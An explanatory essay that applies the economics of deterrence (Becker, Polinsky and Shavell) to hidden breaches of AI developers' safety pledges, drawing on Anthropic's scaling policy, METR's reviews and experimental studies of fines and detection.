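# Severe penalties with rare detection as a deterrent to hidden breaches of AI safety pledges

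## Safety pledges whose breach outsiders cannot see

Companies that develop advanced AI systems promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it, to guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) against theft, or to withhold it if its risks look too high. A safety pledge is any such promise about how a developer will test, secure, limit or release its systems, whether the promise is voluntary, contractual or required by law.

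Anyone can check whether AI developers keep some of their safety pledges. Other pledges concern what happens inside the company, and a developer could commit a hidden breach, breaking one of these for months without any outsider noticing. According to the economist Gary Becker's theory of punishment, a large enough penalty can deter an offence even when the offender is unlikely to be caught. Whether this approach suits AI developers depends first on what they have promised and who could find out if they broke a promise.

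### What developers promise

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets out its main pledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force since July 2026, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and the riskier ones that only its own staff use. It also says it will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and misconduct by insiders. About once a year, it will pay an outside party to review whether it followed its own procedures.

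These undertakings differ in strength. Anthropic describes the goals in its companion Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself. It also lists measures that the whole industry ought to take, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Earlier versions of the policy sounded more binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the early 2026 rewrite, concedes that readers could easily take the old policy for a commitment to pause unilaterally, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Anyone who wants to penalize breaches must first work out which statements are pledges.

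### Which promises an outsider can check

A promise to publish is the easiest to check, because anyone can see when six months have passed without a Risk Report. Limits on release are nearly as visible. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. If the company put a new model on general sale during the pause, its customers would know within hours, but they would not know which newer models its staff were using.

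Outsiders cannot see breaches of pledges about a company's internal use of its models. Anthropic, for example, has promised to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public. Outsiders can read the analysis once it is published, but they cannot see when the company made the determination, so they cannot tell whether the analysis is late. They also have nothing to look for if the company never makes a determination.

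A promised internal test raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and marked the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The company may well be right that it met the goal, but it set, ran and graded the test itself. GovAI, which researches AI governance, writes more generally in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the roadmap and the Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

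Developers have a good reason to keep their security measures secret, because a description full enough for a stranger to verify would also help thieves. Pledges about computing power are hard to check because of the accounting involved. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. To check that, an outsider would need to know how much the company had secured by that date, how it used its machines over the next four years, and which jobs counted as the promised research.

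Hidden breaches do happen, at least small ones. In an October 2024 entry in the policy history on its website, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. Outsiders know about these shortfalls because Anthropic disclosed them. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy then required. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing techniques are more serious in principle, because a model that testers have not pushed hard looks safer than it is.

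### What it took to check one claim

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent much of the autumn of 2026 examining a claim about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody could have settled the claim from public information. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation plausibly accounts for the change. Anthropic has promised a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold.

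Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, which METR also saw. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

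The public wording therefore agreed with the company's private central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure of it the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

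METR's investigation took 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee survey results. The data on unreleased models mattered most to outsiders trying to judge the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument untenable.

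METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

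Other METR reviews drew on less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a weak argument but has little chance of finding a wrong number. Extra material makes wrong numbers easier to find. METR (2026) had some non-public material when it reviewed the February Risk Report, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it.

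All of these checks took place because Anthropic agreed to them, and during the autumn assessment it could decline individual requests for data. A developer that was concealing a breach would have no reason to cooperate in this way. The METR reviews are good evidence of what a check requires, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone would catch a developer that was trying to hide a breach.

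### How a pledge comes to carry a penalty

A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge may lose customers, staff or public trust, but no court will make it pay. Legislators can change that by requiring developers by law to follow their own published rules. California did this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which makes large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the division of labour, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get powers to verify what they claim. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

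A statute of this kind covers only the document that a developer files under it. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance and says it addresses SB 53 in other frameworks. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the statute. The arrangement also lets the company largely decide what it promises.

A contract can also make safety commitments binding, but usually only the parties can enforce it. A hospital or government department that buys access to a model can insist on written terms about testing, security or the handling of its data, and can sue if the developer breaks them. The parties can agree in advance on the damages for a breach. However, a customer who has suffered no loss has little reason to look for a breach. A pledge on a company website is seldom a contract, since the public has given nothing in exchange for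 it.

The remaining route is the law against false statements. In the United States, consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors about matters that would affect a decision to buy shares. The securities rules came to cover Anthropic's statements on this subject when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, then amended the filing on November 10, 2026 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected of future models. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and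 the other the direction of the company's research.

The law here punishes deceptive statements, so a developer may drop a safety test without deceiving anyone if it stops telling people that it runs the test. Announcing a plan that later changes is deceptive only if the developer never meant to carry it out. This route therefore works best against claims of present fact, such as "we test every model before release", and badly against aspirations.

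### Rare detection and impossible proof

For a developer tempted to break a pledge in secret, the detection probability is the chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and gets the developer punished. This is lower than the chance of discovery alone. If outsiders discover one breach in five, and enforcers prove and punish half of those, the detection probability is one in ten. The sanction is the loss the developer then suffers, in money or its equivalent.

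The gain from a breach is whatever the developer earns or saves by breaking its pledge. Skipping a test frees staff and computing power, and it may bring a release forward by weeks. The time saved is probably the larger part of the gain, given how developers see their competition. Anthropic, for example, warns in its policy that if careful companies paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. A one-in-ten chance of losing a given sum costs a tenth of that sum on average, and a developer that cares only about money will compare this cost with its gain.

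A larger sanction raises the expected penalty as long as the probability of detection is above zero, as it is for many hidden breaches. A developer that skips a promised test leaves a gap in its records, and some of its engineers know that they never ran it. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees are to receive the unredacted Risk Reports and can compare them with the public versions. One of these people may disclose the breach, or an unrelated lawsuit may expose the records. The chance of detection in any given year may be low, but a heavier sanction can compensate for that.

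A severe penalty cannot deter a breach that nobody could ever prove. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are dangerous. Even a court with every email and log file would have no way to measure significant effort. The probability of detection is zero, or so close to it that no realistic sanction would matter.

The acceleration threshold shows how one pledge can have both problems. Even with months of access, METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. No prosecutor could prove that the true figure had passed two on a particular day in August. But the company also wrote about the figure in a private document, and anyone who obtains it can compare it with the public one to establish whether anything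 improper occurred. The comparison might show nothing improper, since the private text also recorded the company's view that its estimate was probably too high. Proving a breach of the promise of outside review would also depend on internal records, because the review is due only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. A dated memo recording that conclusion could prove a breach years later, but managers could prevent such proof by deliberately never reaching the conclusion.

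## How a large penalty can offset rare detection

A developer that secretly breaks a pledge gains now and runs a small risk of a large loss later. A short calculation shows how large that loss must be to make breaking the pledge a bad gamble. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham noted the basic formula in 1789, and Gary Becker built a formal theory around it in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the several hundred articles economists have written on the subject since.

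### When a breach stops paying

Take a developer that simply weighs its gain against the expected penalty. Economists call such a party risk neutral, because it minds a risky loss no more than a certain loss of the same average size. If the developer keeps its pledge, it gains nothing and pays nothing. If it breaks the pledge, it collects the gain g every time and pays the sanction F with probability p. On average the breach is worth g − pF. The developer has no reason to go ahead if this amount is zero or less, which gives the condition for deterrence:

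pF ≥ g

Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest sanction that deters:

F ≥ g/p

The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer. Suppose that a developer could gain $500 million by secretly skipping the safety tests it promised and releasing a model some weeks early, and that the chance of detection is 2%. To offset the gain, the sanction must be at least $500 million divided by 0.02, or $25 billion. The developer would pay nothing 49 times out of 50 and $25 billion the other time, for an average of $500 million, which equals its gain.

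The sanction includes any profit the developer has to hand back. If a court takes away the $500 million gain, the fine can be $24.5 billion. Taking away the gain without a fine would hardly deter anyone, because the developer would still keep its $500 million 98% of the time.

The sanction needed depends heavily on p. If the chance of detection is 1%, a sanction of $25 billion costs the developer only $250 million on average, and the breach is very profitable. If the chance is 4%, half the sanction would be enough. Lawmakers will find p hard to estimate because undetected breaches do not appear in any statistics. The developer will act on its own estimate, which may be lower than theirs.

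A developer that breaks its pledges repeatedly is more likely to be caught at least once. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the probability of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of conviction for each offence. If each breach has a 2% chance of detection, ten breaches carry an 18% chance of at least one detection. This strengthens deterrence only if enforcers who find one breach go on to find and punish the others. Otherwise, the developer faces the same odds and the same penalty for each breach as it would for a single one.

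A sanction that meets the condition removes the motive for a breach, but it does not make a breach any easier to catch. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, applies similar reasoning to rival countries. A country caught secretly moving ahead returns to an open race with its rival. In one of its examples, a detection probability of about 32% makes a secret advance no more attractive than cooperation, but a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. In the $25 billion example, a developer that ignored the odds would get away with its breach 98% of the time. The sanction therefore protects the public only if developers compare the expected penalty with the gain from a breach and estimate both roughly correctly.

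### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

A sanction of g/p removes the expected profit from a breach. According to *Whom Should We Punish, and How?* (Hylton, 2018), Bentham and the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria both thought punishment should do this. Becker instead wanted offenders to bear the harm they cause, which leaves them free to go ahead when their gain is larger. The sanction then becomes F = h/p, where h is the harm from one offence. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The fine is $4,000, so an offender expects to pay $1,000 and will commit the act if the gain is more than that.

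Hylton uses railways to explain the appeal of Becker's approach. Trains cause accidents, but few people would want a penalty so heavy that it closed every railway. Making the railways pay for their accidents discourages some services and lets the worthwhile ones continue.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results for a safety pledge. If a regulator puts the harm from the skipped tests at $300 million, the harm-based sanction is $15 billion. The developer then expects to pay $300 million and gain $500 million, so it skips the tests. By Becker's reasoning, this is the right outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. Stigler doubted that offenders' gains should count in this way, and asked what evidence there was that society values what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime.

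For a pledge that a developer should never break, the sanction has to be at least g/p, the gain from a breach divided by the probability of detecting it. If a promised test costs more than it is worth, the developer can say so and change the pledge in public, where others can dispute its figures.

A harm-based sanction also deters every breach if the harm is larger than any developer's gain. With a harm of $2 billion, the sanction h/p is $100 billion, four times what the example requires. But the harm is hard to estimate, because skipping a test will usually hurt nobody but could occasionally contribute to a disaster. If the regulator's estimate is too low, a developer could still profit from breaking the pledge, even after accounting for the expected penalty.

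The gain is hard to estimate too, since the developer knows best what a few weeks' lead is worth. But here the regulator can safely guess high. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when a rule punishes only those who fall below a standard, anyone can avoid the fine by meeting the standard. Suppose a $700 precaution would have prevented the $1,000 harm. With detection at 25%, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution worth taking, and a fine of $40,000 does no damage to people who take it, as long as courts make no mistakes.

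A regulator must also decide whether to punish the breach or the accident that may follow. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. If enforcement is certain, a $1 million sanction for using the tank deters the firm as much as a $10 million sanction for a rupture, and the firm is more likely to be able to pay it.

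With AI the difference could be much larger. If skipping the tests led to a disaster one time in a thousand, a penalty imposed only after disasters would have to reach $500 billion to cancel the $500 million gain, assuming enforcers could trace every disaster to its cause. A penalty for the breach itself would have to reach $25 billion, even though enforcers prove only one breach in fifty.

### Penalties that arrive years later

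So far, the sanction has been assumed to arrive at the same time as the gain. In practice, a developer profits from an early release within months, while an investigation and a trial may take years. Hylton notes that Beccaria and Bentham both held that punishment should be more severe the longer it is delayed.

Money that a developer will lose in five years matters less to it than money it would lose today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Suppose that the developer discounts future sums at 10% a year. A payment of $25 billion in five years then weighs on it like a payment of about $15.5 billion now. With detection at 2%, the expected penalty is worth only $310 million today, and the breach pays again. To restore deterrence, the sanction must grow by the same 10% a year:

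F ≥ g(1 + r)ᵗ/p

Here r is the discount rate and t is the delay in years. After five years the minimum sanction is about $40 billion. It would be $32 billion at a discount rate of 5% and $62 billion at 20%. A young company that is short of cash and struggling to keep up with competitors probably has a high discount rate, so delay weakens the threat most for the developers under the greatest pressure to cut corners.

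Legislators could deal with part of this problem by requiring interest on the penalty from the day of the breach. The interest would cancel the effect of delay only if its rate were at least as high as the developer's discount rate. It would do less to deter a manager who expected to leave the company before the case came to court.

### Becker's case for the largest possible fine

Bentham took the chance of detection as given, and Becker's innovation was to treat it as something society chooses and pays for. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), the reprint of his 1968 essay, he asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish them.

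Better detection takes more investigators, judges and lawyers, who could otherwise be doing other work. A fine uses up almost no resources, because the offender's loss is somebody else's revenue. Becker therefore put the social cost of fines at about zero, apart from the cost of collecting them. Prison has a higher social cost, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

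This difference in cost is a reason to replace detection with larger fines. Polinsky and Shavell begin with a $4,000 fine and a 25% chance of detection, then raise the fine to $10,000 and cut the chance to 10%. An offender expects to pay $1,000 either way, so behaviour stays the same, but the government needs far fewer inspectors. A regulator of AI developers could do the same by letting the chance of detection fall from 2% to 1% and doubling the sanction to $50 billion. The saving could be considerable if every inspection took as long as the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

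Becker wrote that if offenders are risk neutral, society loses least by bringing the probability of conviction arbitrarily close to zero and raising the punishment to match. He did not formally consider an upper limit on fines. Later writers, including Polinsky and Shavell, inferred that the best fine takes everything the offender owns. A larger fine would not deter more, because the offender could not pay it. Hylton describes the resulting system as a single enforcement agent who misses the vast majority of offenders and punishes the few he catches extremely harshly.

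The argument looks strongest for acts that nobody should commit. For such acts, Kaplow (1989) argues in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that if fines had no upper limit, which he concedes is unrealistic, a tiny probability of detection and an enormous fine would deter everyone at negligible cost, and nobody would have to pay the fine.

A regulator would start with a low probability of detecting hidden breaches of AI pledges, rather than choosing one to save money. A larger penalty then replaces inspections that would be very expensive or that the developer could obstruct. This is closer to Bentham's problem than to Becker's, and Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe applies directly.

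Becker warned against applying that rule too broadly. When a society can choose both the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment, and the best policy is not an extreme one, more harmful offences often call for raising both. In American figures for 1960, he found that more serious felonies generally had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. By the same reasoning, a pledge to test a model for dangerous abilities deserves closer inspection and a heavier penalty for breach than a pledge to publish a report by a certain date.

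Becker also acknowledged that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments were very high. The chance of punishment would then fall as the penalty rose, so a larger penalty could deter less. Economists have found other reasons to keep most fines below the maximum, and these apply even if courts are willing to convict.

### Small breaches and large ones

Stigler objected that offenders choose how much harm to do as well as whether to offend. He wrote that if a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Penalties need to provide marginal deterrence, which means that worse offences must carry heavier expected penalties, so that someone who does offend has a reason to do less harm.

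Suppose a developer in serious trouble could gain $600 million by skipping one promised test and $900 million by skipping them all. If either breach carries a $25 billion penalty and a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500 million in both cases. Skipping one test leaves the developer $100 million ahead on average, and skipping them all leaves it $400 million ahead, so it will skip them all. If the penalty for skipping them all were $50 billion, doing so would lose the developer $100 million on average, and it would skip only one test.

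In general, the two expected penalties must differ by at least as much as the two gains. Here the gains differ by $300 million, so with a 2% chance of detection the sanctions must differ by at least $15 billion.

A $25 billion sanction was too small to deter this developer from even the smaller breach. A sanction above $30 billion for one skipped test would have stopped that breach, and one above $45 billion would have stopped both. Marginal deterrence matters only for offenders who commit some breach despite the penalties, but there will be some of these if a regulator underestimates their gains.

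Polinsky and Shavell explain that if sanctions have a ceiling, penalties can rise more steeply with the size of the breach only if the penalties for small breaches are lowered. Some developers will then commit small breaches that they would otherwise have avoided. The alternative is to make detection of large breaches more likely, for example by assigning more investigators to them.

That alternative works poorly when one inspection reveals every kind of breach. An auditor who reads a developer's test records will notice a late test as readily as a missing one. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement, and it gives another reason to keep most fines below the maximum. The regulator must inspect often enough to deter the worst breaches, for which the fine is already as high as it can go. The same inspections catch minor breaches, so a moderate fine is enough for those. If a delay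 like Anthropic's three-day overrun saved a developer $100,000, a fine of $5 million would remove the gain at a 2% chance of detection, and raising the fine to $25 billion would add nothing useful.

### Developers that fear risk

The basic condition assumes that a developer treats a certain loss of $500 million the same as a 2% chance of losing $25 billion. Most people would much prefer the certain loss, since the larger one could ruin them. Polinsky and Shavell show that this risk aversion affects the best fine in two ways.

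A risk-averse party is easier to deter, so the fine can be smaller. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion judges outcomes by the logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to model moderate risk aversion. At a 2% chance of detection, a fine of about $22 billion would offset its $500 million gain.

Fear of a huge fine is also harmful in itself. The fine moves money from one party to another, but the anxiety of the person at risk benefits nobody. Polinsky and Shavell count this anxiety as a loss to society, even when the person is an offender. This loss is greatest when fines are very large and very rare, so it can be better to spend more on detection and impose smaller fines.

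Kaplow extends the point to acts that do more harm than good. In one example, everyone has 12 units of wealth and each offence does 1 unit of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 units by offending, and the tenth would gain 1 unit. Deterring everyone would cost more in inspection than the benefit it would bring. The best policy deters the nine with a detection probability of about 0.6% and a fine of 9.84, although offenders could pay about 11.9. The lower fine requires slightly more inspection, but it reduces the risk to the tenth person, who offends anyway.

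This is a fairly weak argument for leniency toward AI developers. Few people would reduce a penalty to spare a company the worry of getting caught. Polinsky and Shavell also note that if everyone complies and courts make no mistakes, nobody bears the risk, so the largest fine is best after all.

It is unclear how risk averse a developer would be. Shareholders with stakes in many companies can tolerate a large loss at one of them, while a chief executive who would lose a job and a reputation may be much more cautious. Some offenders enjoy risk, and Becker showed that they respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity. Deterring a developer run by such people would take a sanction above $25 billion.

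### Punishing developers that kept their pledges

A court may punish a developer that did nothing wrong, for example because a test log went missing or an evaluator misread an ambiguous promise. Let q be the false-sanction probability, the chance that a developer that kept its pledge is sanctioned.

Such mistakes weaken deterrence, because keeping the pledge no longer guarantees safety. A developer that breaks the pledge still expects g − pF. A developer that keeps it now expects to lose qF. Keeping the pledge is the better choice, or at least no worse, if −qF ≥ g − pF. Rearranging gives

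(p − q)F ≥ g

A penalty deters a breach only to the extent that breaching raises the chance of being punished. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result using separate probabilities for enforcers picking out a party and for a court then wrongly acquitting or wrongly convicting it. Here, p already accounts for wrongful acquittals.

With q at 0.5%, the difference in the example is 1.5 percentage points, and the minimum sanction rises from $25 billion to about $33 billion. A developer that keeps its pledge now faces an expected penalty of about $167 million, which it could avoid by not pledging. Both figures rise quickly as mistakes become more common.

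| Chance of punishing a compliant developer (q) | Minimum sanction | Expected cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 billion | $0 |
| 0.5% | $33 billion | $167 million |
| 1% | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 1.5% | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2% | No sanction deters | – |

*Illustrative figures, with a gain of $500 million and a 2% chance of detection.*

In the last row, a developer is equally likely to be sanctioned whether it keeps or breaks its pledge, so no sanction, however large, gives it a reason to give up the $500 million.

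Mistakes also mean that even if the threat persuaded every developer to keep its pledges, some developers would still be punished, all of them innocent. With imperfect deterrence, the innocent could still easily outnumber the guilty among those punished. If developers kept 950 of 1,000 pledges and broke 50, then at the rates in the example, courts would on average punish about five developers that had kept their pledges and one that had not.

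Polinsky and Shavell show that for risk-neutral parties the best fine is the maximum even when the regulator makes mistakes, because a regulator that investigates less will usually make fewer false accusations too. Suppose it halves its investigations, so that p falls to 1% and q to 0.25%. The minimum sanction doubles to about $67 billion, but a compliant developer's chance of being wrongly sanctioned halves, so its expected cost stays at $167 million.

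A risk-averse developer would be worse off despite having done nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that protecting innocent parties from risk can justify a substantially lower fine, since the people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it. Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, apply this reasoning to price fixing. They reject exorbitant, very rarely imposed penalties because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake efficient business behaviour for collusion. The argument also applies well to vague safety pledges, where an honest developer and a court could easily disagree about what the developer had promised.

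Companies may also protect themselves against mistakes by doing more than the law requires, such as running each test twice and documenting every step. Some of this extra care would be welcome in safety work, but it takes staff and computing power away from other uses, possibly including better tests.

Some false sanctions would be deliberate. Hylton argues that harsh penalties give corrupt officials more leverage to demand bribes, from the innocent as well as the guilty. The danger is greatest under the cheapest version of Becker's system, in which very few officials can each threaten an enormous fine.

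More accurate enforcement reduces both the sanction needed and the burden on honest developers. If better evidence halved q to 0.25% and left p at 2%, the minimum sanction would fall from $33 billion to about $29 billion. If investigators instead doubled p to 4% without accusing any more innocent developers, it would fall to about $14 billion. Either change would cut a compliant developer's expected cost from $167 million to about $71 million.

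## What studies find about severe versus likely punishment

Researchers can test Becker's prediction that a fine ten times larger makes up for a tenth of the chance of punishment.

No study has measured whether any penalty deters hidden breaches of AI safety pledges. The available evidence comes from studies of students in laboratory experiments, drivers, street criminals, price-fixing firms and polluting factories, and some of these resemble an AI developer much more than others.

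### Experiments with a constant expected penalty

In a laboratory, researchers can tell people the exact odds of punishment, then raise the odds while lowering the fine, or the reverse. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, did this with 139 students at the University of Queensland, who each made 30 decisions about whether to obey a regulation. Obeying cost a known amount. Students who disobeyed paid a fine if they were inspected and nothing otherwise. Friesen picked one decision at random to count for real money.

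The most useful rounds were those in which obeying cost more than the expected fine, so a risk-neutral student would disobey. When Friesen made inspection more likely and lowered the fine to keep the expected fine the same, compliance fell significantly in six of ten comparisons. By her estimate, each percentage point added to the inspection probability in this way lowered compliance by slightly less than one point. A large, unlikely fine therefore deterred these students more than a small, likely one. In rounds where the expected fine exceeded the cost of obeying, trading the size of the fine against the chance of inspection made no consistent difference to compliance.

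Attitudes to risk probably explain much of this. Friesen had the students choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83% of them were risk averse. Becker's theory predicts that such people will respond more to the severity of punishment than to its likelihood. Friesen also describes a 1995 experiment on bid rigging by Block and Gerety, who recruited students and prisoners. The students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners more to a higher chance of detection, as one would expect if prisoners enjoy risk. But when Block and Gerety asked both groups about hypothetical gambles, they found no difference in attitudes to risk.

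Engel (2016), in *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment*, found no significant first-round difference between likelier and more severe punishment in how often participants stole or how much they took. The 144 participants in Hamburg, almost all of them students, could take tokens from one another. For one group, the computer checked half the time, confiscated any stolen tokens and fined the thief one additional token for each one stolen. For the other, it checked 37.5% of the time and the fine was 1.66 tokens for each one stolen. Stealing brought no gain on average in either group.

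After eight rounds Engel swapped the regimes, and behaviour changed in ways that were unexpected from either theory or the first round. Participants who moved to rarer checks and heavier charges stole more often and took more. Those who moved the other way seem to have stolen less often, but they took larger amounts when they did steal. Engel concludes that people's reaction to a new penalty can differ from the effect of living under it. This is a problem for field research, which usually has to study what happens when a law changes.

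The experiment closest to corporate wrongdoing is by Wandschneider (2014), who had 180 students at the University of East Anglia play firms that could agree to fix prices in markets of three. In some markets, a cartel had a 10% chance of being caught and fined 8 points per member; in others, the chance was 20% and the fine was 4 points. The expected fine was 0.8 points per member either way. Students chose to collude 51% of the time under the rare, heavy fine, 50% under the frequent, light one, and 77% when there was no penalty.

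Those choices fit Becker's model well. Working cartels existed in 45% of markets under the heavy fine and 35% under the light one, which fits the model less clearly. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 12 markets in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for more frequent detection.

The results changed when Wandschneider let firms report their own cartel in return for a lower fine, as many competition authorities do. Cartels then existed in 9% of markets under the rare, heavy fine and 22% under the frequent, light one. In the published version, *Anti-trust and the 'Beckerian Proposition'* (2018), Chowdhury and Wandschneider attribute the gap to a behavioural bias and argue that agencies could save money by investigating less and raising fines. However, 10% was only the chance that the computer found a cartel in these markets.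 Any member could also expose it, so the total chance of punishment was higher. The experiment supports heavy fines combined with a way for participants to confess, which is a different policy from heavy fines alone.

Other experiments have had mixed results (Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee, 2021). Wandschneider's survey of them includes work by Anderson and Stafford, who punished people for failing to contribute to a shared fund and found that raising the fine had about a third more effect than raising the odds of punishment. It also includes an experiment on stealing by Hörisch and Strassmair, in which different combinations of fine and odds deterred equally well if the expected fine was the same. But only high expected fines reduced theft, and intermediate ones made people take more. *Deterrence or Punishment* (2026) compared three schemes with the same expected punishment in another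 shared-fund experiment. A medium fine with medium odds produced more cooperation than either a rare, heavy fine or a frequent, light one.

Few of these experiments test odds of detection as low as those for a hidden breach. The chance of being caught was never below 10% in Wandschneider's experiment, and the chance of a check was never below 37.5% in Engel's. Severity may have little effect when the odds are much lower. In an experiment where participants had a 1% chance of being checked for cheating on a five-minute quiz, varying the punishment did not seem to change how much they cheated, even when they could lose their own money. This is discouraging for a strategy that relies on severe penalties at odds of 1% or 2%, though the sums in a laboratory are tiny and nobody there risks losing a company.

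### Fines for drivers and prison for criminals

Traffic fines test deterrence outside the laboratory. *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2004) used traffic data from a series of experiments in Israel and San Francisco and found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose. Wandschneider gives the estimated elasticity as 0.20 to 0.30, so a 10% larger fine cut violations by about 2% to 3%. An earlier version of the paper also reported an elasticity of 0.15 to 0.22 for changes in the chance of detection.

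The two ranges overlap, roughly as Becker's model predicts for people who are close to risk neutral. If the same elasticities held over a tenfold change, a fine ten times larger would cut violations by 37% to 50%, and a chance of detection ten times higher would cut them by 29% to 40%. This is a large extrapolation, but it illustrates that larger fines and more likely detection could be good substitutes even if many drivers kept offending. In experiments on tax evasion, detection had a slightly larger effect than penalties. A review that Wandschneider cites reports elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 for audit rates and below 0.1 for penalties.

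Research on prison sentences offers much less support for severe penalties. In his 2017 review, *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He rejects many older studies because their methods could not distinguish the effect of punishment on the crime rate from the effect of the crime rate on punishment. He also criticises studies that confused deterrence with the crime prevented simply by locking offenders away.

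Nagin relies instead on five studies that he finds convincing. One of them, by Helland and Tabarrok, examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Police arrested these people about 20% less often than comparable people whose second trial had ended in a conviction for a lesser offence, which is a moderate effect for such a long sentence. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Lee and McCrary found no statistically significant drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and came under the adult courts.

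By contrast, a randomized trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that people who owed court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. Nagin infers that a short sentence can deter a good deal, while lengthening an already long one adds little or perhaps nothing. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, goes further in drawing on his work. It advises policymakers that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they have only a slim chance of being caught.

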